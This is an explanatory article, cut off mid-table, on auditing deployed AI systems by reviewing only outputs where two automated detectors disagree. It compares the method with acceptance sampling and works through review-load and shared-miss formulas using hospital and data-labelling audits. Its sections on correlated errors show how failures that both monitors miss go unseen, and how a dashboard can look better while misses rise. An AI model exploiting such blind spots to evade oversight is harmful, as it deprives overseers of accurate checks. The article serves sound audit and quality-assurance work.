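# Auditing a deployed AI system by reviewing only the cases where two detectors disagree: what acceptance sampling teaches and where correlated errors break the method

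## What is disagreement-only review, and how does it differ from acceptance sampling?

Disagreement-only review is a method of auditing an automated system that produces more outputs than experts can read. Two automated detectors each flag or pass every output, and human experts read only the outputs on which the detectors disagree. Researchers have used versions of it on software that analyses medical scans and on program-generated labels for training data. Acceptance sampling, an older method from factory quality control, also addresses a shortage of inspectors. An inspector examines a random sample from a batch of goods, and the customer accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defects in the sample.

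Both methods spare experts most of the reading. Experts who review only disagreements look where mistakes are likely, but learn nothing directly about the outputs on which the detectors agreed. The random sample used in acceptance sampling may contain hardly any mistakes, but experts can use the few they find to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

### An audit with two detectors

Fourteen American hospitals ran a commercial program that detects bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) assessed the program by comparing its results on 29,766 scans with those of a panel of eight large language models. The models processed the conclusion of the radiologist's written report on each scan, and the panel recorded a bleed if at least four of them found one there. Two experienced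 radiologists then reviewed every case where the program and the panel disagreed, along with a small number where they agreed. In all, they reread 1,726 report conclusions, about 6% of the total.

A failure, in an audit of this kind, is an output of the audited system that an ideal expert would judge unacceptable, such as an all-clear on a scan that shows a bleed. A detector is any automated judge that flags or passes an output. Two detectors with two possible verdicts each sort the outputs into four cells:

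| | Detector B flags | Detector B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A flags | Both-flag case: usually blocked, no expert sees it | Disagreement: an expert decides |
| Detector A passes | Disagreement: an expert decides | Both-pass case: usually released, no expert sees it |

The both-flag and both-pass cases are the agreed cases, and the detectors' joint verdict on them stands even if it is wrong. If both detectors flag a sound output, the operator withholds something useful. If both pass a failure, the error is a shared miss. This is normally more dangerous, because the failure reaches a user and no step of the audit brings it to an expert. In the hospital audit, a shared miss would be a bleed that the program did not flag and the radiologist's report also left out, so the language models had nothing to find.

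The table sorts cases by verdict. Sorting them by error is harder because someone must first establish the truth about every case, including those where the verdicts agree. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes doing this to audit clinicians and language models side by side. Evaluators score both against a reference standard fixed in advance and record each case as a shared success, a clinician-only error, a model-only error or a shared error. In the paper's illustration of 1,000 cases, 8.0% have clinician-only errors, 6.0% have model-only errors and 1.5% have shared errors. If the verdicts were yes-or-no, disagreement-only review would send experts the 140 cases with a single error. The 15 shared errors would go unreviewed, indistinguishable from the 845 shared successes because the clinician and model agree in both groups.

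### Where the two verdicts come from

In one arrangement, two monitors check the system's outputs. For example, a company with a customer-service chatbot might run both a safety classifier and an LLM judge (a large language model that grades outputs) on every reply. The two monitors are detectors A and B, and the chatbot itself is not a detector.

In the other arrangement, the system's own verdict is detector A and a single added checker is detector B. This suits a system whose output is already a judgement, such as the bleed detector, where an alert counts as a flag and an all-clear as a pass. The checker may repeat the system's task or work from other evidence. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) repeats the task by training an ensemble of separate models to look for bleeds, and uses their level of agreement with the commercial program to measure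 confidence in each result. Flanders and colleagues used other evidence, since their language models worked from reports, not images.

Both arrangements produce the same table, because each case gets two verdicts and experts review the cases where those verdicts differ. The cell for cases flagged by both has a somewhat different meaning in each arrangement. With two monitors, a mistake in that cell means the user loses a sound reply. When one of the verdicts is the system's own, a false alarm is itself a failure of the system, and experts won't see it if the checker repeats it.

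A system that writes answers instead of raising flags also fits, but half of the table is empty because issuing an answer counts as passing it. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 12,726 product records, each with a machine-generated label for whether the product text supports a stated attribute, such as a colour. The checker was a vote among 21 judge configurations, made from seven language models with three prompts each. The vote matched the original label in 11,310 cases (88.9%), which the team accepted without human review, and contradicted it in 1,416, which went to an expert. An expert also checked 400 of the agreed cases, a precaution that pure disagreement-only review omits.

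In practice, audits differ in which cells of the table they review. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, looked only for findings that radiologists had missed. An outside radiologist therefore reviewed just one of the two disagreement cells, the 5,289 X-rays out of 25,104 on which image software had found something that the written report seemed to lack. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* used a wider rule. Two radiologists and three programs judged 3,902 head scans, and adjudicators examined all 385 that any of the five had flagged, including those that all five flagged. They did not examine the 3,517 scans that all five passed, just as disagreement-only review leaves out cases that both detectors pass.

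Some operators also use a person as one of the two detectors. In the video-moderation pipeline of *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), a model's label is accepted immediately if the model is highly confident. Otherwise a human labels the video too. If the two labels agree, that label is accepted; if they disagree, a second human labels the video and the majority label is used. Using another model as the second labeller would have saved more labour, but the operators decided against it because additional models mostly repeated the first one's label, so the vote would have added little.

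### How acceptance sampling works

Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, developed the basic concepts of acceptance sampling with Harry Romig and others, according to ASQ, a professional society for quality control. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) set out to protect the buyer of a batch from defective material at the least inspection expense. The US military applied the approach to bullets during the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, while testing none could have led to malfunctions in battle.

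The batch being judged is called the lot, which for an AI system might be one week's outputs. A single-sampling plan specifies a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector draws n items at random from the lot and accepts the lot if c or fewer of them fail. Otherwise the customer rejects it, which for an AI system could mean withholding the week's outputs or reading all of them.

How often will a plan accept a lot of a given quality? Suppose that each output has the same probability p of being a failure, independently of the others. The chance that one particular set of d items in the sample consists of failures and the remaining n − d items are sound is pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ. There are C(n, d) ways to choose which d items those are. The plan accepts the lot when d is anything from 0 to c, so the probabilities for those values add up:

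P(accept) = Σ C(n, d) · pᵈ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, for d = 0, 1, …, c

This binomial formula is an approximation when the lot is finite, because each item the inspector draws slightly changes the mixture that remains. For a lot of N items containing D failures, the exact (hypergeometric) version replaces each term with C(D, d) · C(N − D, n − d) / C(N, n). *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) gives the usual rule of thumb that the binomial is adequate when the sample is no more than a tenth of the lot.

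The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* works through a plan that samples 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective (n = 134, c = 3). If 1% of the lot is defective, the exact probabilities of drawing zero, one, two or three defective items are 23.6%, 36.8%, 25.7% and 10.5%, so the plan accepts the lot with probability 96.6%. That probability falls to about 73% if 2% of the lot is defective, 41% at 3% and 7.8% at 5%. The binomial approximation gives 95.4% at 1% and 9.3% at 5%, which is slightly off because the sample is 13% of the lot.

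The plan's operating characteristic curve plots these probabilities against the lot's true failure rate. It starts at 100% for a flawless lot and falls as the lot gets worse. The curve gives the two risks that matter most to the parties. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a good lot, here 3.4% if "good" means 1% defective. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a bad lot, here 7.8% if "bad" means 5% defective. Planners usually aim for a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%. In a range between the good and bad levels, the plan is about as likely to accept a lot as to reject it, and narrowing that range takes a larger sample. Other designs reduce average inspection by taking a second sample only if the first is inconclusive, or by inspecting a continuous flow.

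The saving from reading only 134 items out of 1,000 is proportionally greater for larger lots, because the sample size hardly grows with the lot. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, applied acceptance sampling to labels in machine-learning datasets and tested it on two whose error rates earlier researchers had measured. They treated 2% wrong labels as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable. With those limits, a dataset of 3,380 sentences needed a sample of 278, and one of 24,799 sentences needed 305. Nearly all samples correctly led to rejection of the smaller dataset, which had 6.4% errors, and most correctly led to acceptance of the larger one, which had 2.0%.

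This property makes random auditing practical for very large AI services. With c = 0, a single failure in the sample is enough to reject the lot, so the probability that the lot passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies this reasoning to a company that secretly departs from the computation it has promised to run on customers' requests. If the company cheats on a tenth of requests and the test detects only one in a hundred of those, checking about 3,000 randomly chosen requests still gives a 95% chance of at least one detection, even if the service handles billions a day.

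### Screening is a different job from sampling

The word "audit" covers two tasks that inspectors have long kept separate. *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a US Atomic Energy Commission standard for buyers of reactor components, calls inspecting every unit "screening" and inspecting fewer "sampling". Screening finds the defective units so that someone can remove or repair them. Sampling measures the lot against a quality standard, and suits cases where the buyer can tolerate some proportion of defects. Where a single defective unit would have serious and unacceptable consequences, "only 100 percent (or more) inspection is appropriate", according to the commission's standard.

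Random sampling is a poor way to remove failures. If a lot of 1,000 items contains ten failures, a random sample of 134 will include 1.3 of them on average. The lot will probably pass, and the other eight or nine failures will ship with it. NIST stresses that the plan's main purpose is to decide whether to accept or reject the lot, not to estimate its quality. Factories sometimes combine this decision with removing failures by inspecting every item in a rejected lot and replacing the defective ones they find, so the random sample determines which lots are screened.

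Disagreement-only review screens the disagreement cells and takes no sample from the agreed ones. As screening it can be very productive. In the chest X-ray audit, the outside radiologist dismissed most of the 5,289 discrepancies within seconds, finished in under five hours, and passed 47 to the hospitals, whose own radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant oversights. A random sample of the same size would have caught about seven of those 35. (The screening is not always quite complete. In the trial that *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes, experts got through 26,505 disagreements between software and radiologists, which was 94% of them.)

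But the audit did not measure how many oversights occurred among the 19,815 X-rays on which the software and the report did not conflict. Some of these may contain a nodule that both the radiologist and the software missed, so the 35 oversights found set no upper limit on the total. Klie and colleagues similarly argue that algorithms that flag suspicious labels are useful for cleaning datasets, but that the labels they select can give a biased estimate of overall quality. They also warn that agreement between annotators does not guarantee correctness, since widely used datasets with high agreement still contain a noticeable share of errors.

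### A flat curve for shared misses

Disagreement-only review can be given an operating characteristic curve, as acceptance sampling can, but its probability of accepting a lot does not depend on how many failures both detectors pass. Suppose auditors accept or reject a lot by a fixed rule, which can use anything on record: the number of outputs in each cell, the number of disagreements that experts judged to be failures, and the details of those failures. If a failure that both detectors pass replaces a sound output in the both-pass cell, the cell counts stay the same, and experts review the same disagreements and reach the same conclusions. The rule therefore gives the same verdict, even after forty such replacements.

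Let k be the number of failures among the disagreements and s the number of failures that both detectors miss. If the cell counts and the disagreements are held fixed, P(accept | k, s) = P(accept | k), so the probability of acceptance does not depend on s.

This example compares disagreement-only review with the textbook acceptance sampling plan on a lot of 1,000 outputs. Ten failures always cause disagreement, while the number of failures that both detectors miss increases. The random sample comes from the whole lot, before anyone has corrected or blocked any outputs.

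| Shared misses | All failures in the lot | Chance that the random-sampling plan accepts | Failures that disagreement-only review finds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 (1%) | 97% | 10 |
| 10 | 20 (2%) | 73% | 10 |
| 20 | 30 (3%) | 41% | 10 |
| 40 | 50 (5%) | 8% | 10 |

The sampling plan can catch shared misses because it selects cases without regard to the detectors' decisions. Each failure in the lot has the same 13.4% chance of being sampled, whichever cell it is in. Under disagreement-only review, a failure in the both-pass cell has no chance of being reviewed, no matter how many disagreements the experts read or how skilled they are.

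Disagreements alone do not establish the ratio between failures that only one detector passes and failures that both pass. Auditors who treat a rise in disagreements as a warning of more shared misses are presuming that ratio. They may well be right, since a system that gets worse will usually produce more failures of every sort. But the ratio can also change. If an update causes detector B to repeat more of detector A's misses, failures move from a disagreement cell into the both-pass cell. Experts then find fewer failures and the lot appears to have improved, although the system is producing as many as before.

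### What acceptance sampling takes for granted

The sampling plan's falling curve depends on conditions that an AI audit may not meet, the most basic of which is random selection. The Atomic Energy Commission's standard and ASTM's *E2762 10*, an industrial standard for sampling plans, both require inspectors to choose units at random "without regard to their quality". Disagreement-only review breaks this condition by design, because it selects outputs using the detectors' verdicts, which are judgements of quality. A 30% failure rate among the disagreements is therefore weak evidence of the failure rate in the whole lot, and 134 disagreements can't replace 134 random outputs in the formula.

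Maisano and colleagues note that the traditional standards also assume an inspector who catches every defect in the sample and rejects no sound unit. Real inspectors miss some defects and reject some sound units. These errors flatten the curve, so the plan accepts bad lots more often than the formula predicts, and good lots less often. For AI outputs, the inspector is a human expert, and experts disagree on some questions. In the hospital audit, 236 of the 1,726 report conclusions that the radiologists reread were too ambiguous or incomplete to establish whether there was a bleed.

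The Atomic Energy Commission also wants each lot to be uniform, with units of a single type made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time. A week of chatbot replies could mix languages, subjects and kinds of user. An auditor can still judge such a lot fairly as a whole from a random sample, but a low overall failure rate can hide a small group of outputs in which failures are common, such as answers to medical questions in one language. Clustered errors also cause trouble if the auditor samples whole conversations but counts each reply as a separate draw. Klie and colleagues avoided a similar problem in one dataset by counting errors per sentence, since labels within a sentence often depend on one another.

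The last condition is that the process is stable, because the binomial formula treats p as a fixed property of that process. The exact formula doesn't need this assumption for a single finished lot, which contains a definite number of failures however they arose. But an operator who wants to rely on this week's verdict next week does need stability, since a new model version, a rewritten prompt or a different mix of users can change p before anyone draws a new sample.

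## How much expert review does it save?

Under disagreement-only review, the experts' workload is the number of outputs on which the two detectors disagree. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, five numbers determine it: the failure rate, each detector's miss rate (the share of failures it passes) and each detector's false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs it flags).

### The review load

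Let p be the failure rate, m₁ and f₁ the miss rate and false-alarm rate of detector A, and m₂ and f₂ those of detector B. A failure causes a disagreement if exactly one detector misses it. The probability that A misses it and B catches it is m₁(1 − m₂), and the probability of the reverse is m₂(1 − m₁). A sound output causes a disagreement if exactly one detector raises a false alarm, which by the same reasoning has probability f₁(1 − f₂) + f₂(1 − f₁). Failures make up a share p of the outputs and sound outputs the remaining 1 − p, so the share of outputs that goes to experts is:

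review load = p[m₁(1 − m₂) + m₂(1 − m₁)] + (1 − p)[f₁(1 − f₂) + f₂(1 − f₁)]

Multiplying the rates like this assumes that A is just as likely to miss a failure that B misses as one that B catches, and just as likely to flag a sound output that B flags as one that B passes. The verdicts will still be related, since both detectors flag failures more often than sound outputs. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) proves the corresponding result for three classifiers. If their errors are uncorrelated, the mix of true labels in a test and each classifier's accuracy on each label determine how often each of the eight combinations of verdicts occurs.

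Consider a lot of 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are failures. Detector A misses 10% of failures and falsely flags 2% of sound outputs. Detector B is somewhat worse, missing 20% and falsely flagging 3%. With independent errors, the lot divides as follows (rounding puts some sums out by one):

| | Failures | Sound outputs | All outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 720 | 59 | 779 |
| Only A flags | 180 | 1,921 | 2,101 |
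| Only B flags | 80 | 2,911 | 2,991 |
| Both pass | 20 | 94,109 | 94,129 |

Experts read the two middle rows, about 5,091 cases or 5.1% of the lot, and find 260 failures. They would have to read about 26,000 randomly chosen outputs to find that many. Both detectors miss the 20 failures in the last row, and that number would be higher if the detectors tended to miss the same failures.

About one in 20 disagreements is a failure, compared with one in 4,700 cases that both detectors pass. Among outputs that only A flags, about one in 12 is a failure, compared with about one in 37 among those that only B flags. Experts who are short of time will therefore find more failures per hour by reviewing the outputs that only A flags. But the outputs that only B flags include 80 of the 100 failures that A missed, and catching those is the main reason for running a second detector.

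### Why false alarms dominate

About 95% of the disagreements in the example (4,831 of 5,091) are sound outputs that one detector wrongly flagged. When failures are rare and both false-alarm rates are low, the review load is close to the sum of those two rates, which here is 2% + 3% = 5%.

Reducing false alarms therefore saves the experts far more reading than improving detection. Halving both detectors' false-alarm rates would cut the load from 5,091 cases to 2,705, while halving their miss rates would cut it only to 4,971. Better detection is still worthwhile because halving the miss rates would reduce the cases that both detectors miss from 20 to 5.

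The review load also depends little on the quality of the audited system. Doubling the number of failures to 2,000 would add only 211 reviews, an increase of 4%, and experts would still have to review 4,880 cases from a flawless system. An audit team therefore can't infer from a steady weekly workload that the system's quality is steady. The number of failures that experts confirm is more informative, since doubling the failures would double it from 260 to 520. With these detectors, false alarms would outnumber failures among the disagreements at any failure rate below about 16%.

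If experts also reviewed the cases that both detectors flagged, they would have 779 more reviews to do, raising their load by 15%, to 5.9% of the lot. They could then release the 59 sound outputs among those cases, and they would see 980 of the 1,000 failures.

This extra review adds little work only if the detectors rarely raise the same false alarm. It would add a lot in UK breast screening, where two people read each mammogram and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five screening services, three of which sent only disagreements to the panel. At those three, the panels reviewed 2.7% to 3.9% of women, while another 2.3% to 3.2% went straight to a clinic because both readers had flagged them. Sending this second group to the panels would have increased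 the panels' caseload by 68% to 115%. Screening detected cancer in only about 0.8% of women, so most of the shared flags were false alarms. If each reader wrongly flagged about 5% of healthy women and their errors were independent, both would flag only about 0.25% of them. At two of the three services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which probably accounts for some of the overlap.

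### Loads that hospitals have measured

Several hospital audits review only one kind of disagreement, in which software flags a scan and the radiologist's report does not. *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (Wismüller, Stockmaster and Vosoughi, 2022) applied this rule to 1,936 consecutive emergency head scans. A commercial program looked for bleeds in the images, language-processing software looked for them in the written reports, and a neuroradiologist examined the 29 scans that only the image program had flagged. In six of these, the report did mention a bleed but the language software had missed it. Six of the other 23 scans showed a bleed that the radiologist had not reported.

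Wismüller and colleagues report that their method reduces expert review by 98.5%, but that is compared with rereading every scan, which hospitals don't normally do. In the random peer review that they criticise, a radiologist typically checks about two earlier cases at the start of a shift. Compared with random review, their method finds more errors per scan reviewed. A random selection of 29 scans would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of including any of the six missed bleeds.

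*Cross-Check QA* (2023) reports an even smaller review load at a health system that checked CT scans for bleeds in the head, fractures in the neck and clots in the lungs. Over two and a half years, software interpreted 111,674 scans alongside radiologists and marked 12,412 as positive. Only 46 went to the quality team, and 26 of those were missed diagnoses. A scan was sent for review only if the software had flagged it, the radiologist's report was negative and the radiologist had not opened the software's result. The load was small partly because the last condition excluded disagreements in which the radiologist had seen the alert, including any the radiologist had wrongly dismissed.

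The chest X-ray audit by Topff and colleagues had a much heavier review load, with software and report in conflict on 21.1% of X-rays. The software could raise a false alarm about any of several findings, from lung nodules to misplaced tubes. Some radiologists' wording also added conflicts, because the software flagged a discrepancy if a report did not name each finding explicitly. In a sample of 529 reports from the conflicting cases, 18% contained general phrases such as "known extensive disease".

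In another breast-screening study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) ran an AI system alongside the normal screening of 10,889 women in Scotland. Senior readers reviewed the case again whenever the AI flagged a woman whom the human readers had decided not to recall. The table compares the four audits with the corresponding row of the numerical example, which covers the cases that B flags and A passes.

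| Audit | Cases reviewed | Share of all cases | Errors confirmed | Share of reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Cross-Check QA*, CT scans | 46 | 0.04% | 26 | 57% |
| Wismüller and colleagues, head scans | 29 | 1.5% | 6 | 21% |
| Numerical example, only B flags | 2,991 | 3.0% | 80 | 2.7% |
| de Vries and colleagues, mammograms | 1,345 | 12.4% | 11 | 0.8% |
| Topff and colleagues, chest X-rays | 5,289 | 21.1% | 35 | 0.7% |

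Audits with heavier review loads found errors in a smaller share of reviews, as expected if false alarms account for most of the difference in load. The audits also looked for different conditions and counted errors differently, so the table can't be used to rank the software.

Operators can often reduce the number of expert reviews by making a detector less sensitive. De Vries and colleagues calculated that a stricter threshold would have cut their extra reviews by a third, from 1,345 to 896, and still flagged ten of the eleven additional cancers.

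### When a person is one of the detectors

Some of the best evidence on workload comes from systems in which AI replaces only one of two human readers. The possible saving is smaller than with two automated detectors because a person still reads every case. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculate the workload from α, the share of images on which the first two readers disagree. Two human readers and a human arbitrator need 2 + α human readings per image, while an AI, one human reader and a human arbitrator need 1 + α, so the saving can never exceed half. If both detectors are automated, experts perform only α readings per output, which is 0.051 in the numerical example.

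The study used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, which three specialists had each labelled independently. Baek and colleagues combined those labels with an AI system's outputs to work out what would have happened under each arrangement. The AI and a specialist disagreed on 1.8% to 2.3% of images for diabetic retinopathy, 7.3% for retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) and 6.8% to 11.2% for age-related macular degeneration. Using the AI would have reduced the number of human readings by 46% to 49%.

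The vein-occlusion result shows how false alarms can determine how many images need arbitration. Specialists differed from one another about this disease on only 0.2% to 0.3% of images. The AI missed just two of 329 true cases, but it raised 492 false alarms among 6,881 images. Those false alarms, 7.1% of the images, made up almost the entire disagreement rate and so caused nearly all the arbitration.

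For macular degeneration, changing the AI's threshold to raise its target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5% increased disagreements from between 4% and 7% of images to between 10% and 17%. With one pair of specialists, it also raised the share of diseased eyes that the whole process caught from 85% to 94%, so a low review load shouldn't be the only aim when choosing a threshold.

### More than two detectors

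If only unanimous verdicts are accepted, adding a detector can never reduce the number of disagreements and will normally increase it. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) had three language models decide which scientific abstracts were relevant to a literature review. Across six datasets, all three agreed on between 57% and 85% of abstracts, leaving 15% to 43% for people to review. The models were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, so current models might well give different figures. In the proposed procedure, several people also screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts at the start to check that the models perform well enough, and this work reduces the saving.

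*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* uses an ensemble of five models to monitor a commercial program that detects bleeds on head scans. In 1,302 of 2,919 scans, at least one of the five models contradicted the program. If radiologists reviewed all of these, they would review 45% of the scans. The program was wrong in 454 of the 1,302, so about a third of the reviews would find an error. It was also wrong in 138 scans on which all five models agreed with it. Most of those showed an extremely faint bleed or something that closely resembled one.

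The Stanford team that built the monitor required more than one model to disagree with the program before raising an alert. When the program reported a bleed, the monitor raised an alert only if at most two of the five models agreed. When the program reported no bleed, all five had to disagree. The team calculated the effect of these rules at different rates of disease. For scans that the program had reported as clear, acting on the alerts improved accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms if 30% of patients had a bleed, with needless alerts on 1.1% of cases. If only 5% had a bleed, the improvement fell to 0.41% and needless alerts rose to 1.4%. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), concluded that false alarms often outweigh the gains on such scans when disease is rare, and recommends adjusting the thresholds to each clinical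 setting.

### Hard cases take longer

Counting cases overstates the expert time saved if cases where the detectors disagree take longer to judge than ordinary outputs. They often do, because these cases may well be ambiguous.

Kelly and colleagues used the records of 115,973 women to simulate replacing the second human reader with Google's mammography AI. Ordinary screening reads fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but arbitration reads rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The total number of reads fell by 43%. In an earlier study, an arbitration read took 132 seconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for an ordinary one, so the team also calculated the saving with each arbitration counted as five reads, which reduced it to 32.1%. The AI would stop saving time if an arbitration took as long as about 25 ordinary reads.

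Total reading time can fall even as the most senior staff get busier, because some services let radiographers do the ordinary reads but not the arbitrations. How much arbitration increases depends on local rules. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) found that arbitrations rose by 142% at a centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at one that arbitrated every recall.

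*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on old records may underestimate the arbitration burden. Results from Kelly and colleagues support this concern. They ran their AI on new patients, without letting it influence care, at a threshold they had set using data mostly from 2016. In the first weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. An operator who had planned staffing from the old data would have had far too few arbitrators.

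Some disagreements, however, take little time to review, as in the chest X-ray audit. De Vries and colleagues timed their additional reviews with a stopwatch and found that about 90% took less than a minute, no longer than an ordinary first read at that centre. The slower reviews were more likely to lead to a recall, which happened for fewer than 1% of the women whose cases took under 30 seconds and 31% of those whose cases took more than two minutes.

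The saving also depends on how many experts judge each case. In the main arrangement modelled by de Vries and colleagues, the AI also replaced some second reads. The saving was 31% if one senior reader reviewed each additional case and 19% if three did.

In the numerical example, reviewing only the 5,091 disagreements saves 95% of the experts' time only if a disagreement takes no longer to judge than an average output. If each took five times as long, as Kelly and colleagues assumed for arbitration, the reviews would take as much time as 25,456 average outputs, and the saving would be about 75%.

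## What happens to missed failures when the detectors' errors are correlated?

The 20 shared misses in the numerical example depend on the two detectors erring independently. Real detectors often miss the same failures, and the number of shared misses can then be several times higher even if neither detector is less accurate.

### The shared-miss formula

For each true failure in a lot, let X₁ equal 1 if detector A misses it and 0 if A catches it, and let X₂ be the same for detector B. The average of X₁ over all the failures is A's miss rate, m₁, and the average of X₂ is B's, m₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only if both detectors miss, so its average is the shared-miss rate, m₁₂.

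The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = m₁₂ − m₁m₂

The covariance is zero if the misses are independent, and positive if they coincide more often than chance would produce. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ. Because X₁ is always 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so the average of X₁² is also m₁ and the variance of X₁ is m₁ − m₁², or m₁(1 − m₁). Substituting and rearranging gives the shared-miss rate:

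m₁₂ = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for pairs of language models that both accept a false claim. The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the excess due to correlation.

The shared-miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, the square root is √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.80), or 0.12, and the shared-miss rate reaches its limit of 10% when ρ is (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.12, or 0.667. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the worst possible for these two detectors. Only detectors with equal miss rates can have a correlation of 1.

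Coverage is the share of the better detector's misses that the other detector exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − m₁₂ / min(m₁, m₂)

The next table applies both formulas to the lot of 100,000 outputs with 1,000 failures. The false alarms remain independent, so experts always review 4,831 sound outputs.

| ρ among failures | Shared misses | Coverage | Failures found among disagreements | Cases reviewed |
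|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 80% | 260 | 5,091 |
| 0.4 | 68 | 32% | 164 | 4,995 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 8% | 116 | 4,947 |
| 0.667 (maximum) | 100 | 0% | 100 | 4,931 |

In the last row, B misses every failure that A misses. The experts still confirm 100 failures, but A had flagged all of them. All 2,911 outputs that only B flags are false alarms.

Correlation increases the number of failures both detectors miss by a larger factor when each detector misses few failures. Two detectors that each miss 1% of failures would both miss one failure in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but about 41 in 10,000 if their errors had a correlation of 0.4.

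### Fewer failures found, more failures missed

Suppose an update to detector B raises ρ from 0 to 0.4 but leaves both detectors' miss rates and false-alarm rates unchanged. Shared misses rise from 20 to 68. However, the audit team's dashboard shows confirmed failures dropping from 260 to 164 and the review load falling by 2%, so the system appears to have improved.

Monitoring each detector separately wouldn't reveal the change, because each flags as many outputs as before. The only sign in the cell counts is a rise from 779 to 827 in cases that both detectors flag, and a few more shared false alarms would cause the same rise.

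If false alarms also become correlated, the dashboard looks even better. The same formula works for sound outputs, with false-alarm rates in place of miss rates. At a correlation of 0.4, the detectors would share 1,005 false alarms instead of 59, and the review load would fall to 3,104 cases, 39% below the original. The operator would withhold 946 more sound outputs, and experts would review none of them.

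Something similar happened in a network security experiment. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) used two classifiers to sort network traffic records into four levels of severity. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other looked up the five most similar past cases. When the team replaced a forest of 200 trees with one of 500 and trimmed its inputs, the forest's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 80.7% and disagreements fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of cases. But the combined system's dangerous errors, in which it rated a case as less severe than it was, rose from 1.8% to 2.2% of cases. About nine in ten of those errors were on cases where the classifiers agreed, and the number on such cases rose from roughly 1,365 to 1,625 among 82,332 cases.

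These are small changes from a single pair of configurations. On a second dataset, of hospital readmissions, disagreement and dangerous errors changed in the same directions but by even less. The nine-in-ten figure is also partly due to the system's design, because it adopted the more severe verdict whenever the classifiers disagreed, which removed most of the dangerous errors from the disagreements. Of all errors, dangerous or not, 57% were on cases where the classifiers agreed.

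### Why a correlation over all cases gives the wrong answer

McDonnell and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.612 between the two classifiers' errors. One classifier was wrong on 19.3% of cases and the other on 19.7%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which matches what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.612. But these figures count both overstated and understated severity as errors, so they don't show how often both classifiers understated the severity of the same case.

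The formula works for any set of cases, provided both error rates and the correlation come from that set. For shared misses, the set is the true failures. If failures are rare, a correlation measured over all outputs mostly reflects false alarms, because nearly all outputs are sound.

In the numerical example, the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.4 on failures and zero on sound outputs, which gives an overall correlation of 0.025. An auditor who put that overall figure into the formula would predict 23 shared misses when there were 68. If the correlation were instead zero on failures and 0.4 on sound outputs, the overall figure would be 0.38, and the auditor would predict 66 shared misses when there were 20.

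For this reason, medical statisticians treat two tests' correlation among sick patients separately from their correlation among healthy ones. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the rule that a patient counts as positive if either of two tests is positive. This rule misses a sick patient only if both tests miss the disease, so the correlation among sick patients affects how many the pair catches, while the correlation among healthy patients affects only the number of false alarms. Veterinary researchers make the same separation in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal infection in sheep.

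### Correlated misses without a common cause

Two detectors can make correlated errors even if nothing connects them, because some failures are hard for almost any detector to catch. If A misses a failure, that failure is more likely to be a hard one, so B is more likely to miss it too.

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 failures are easy and 200 are hard, and that on any given failure the two detectors err independently:

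| | Failures | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 800 | 2% (16) | 5% (40) | 0.1% (0.8) |
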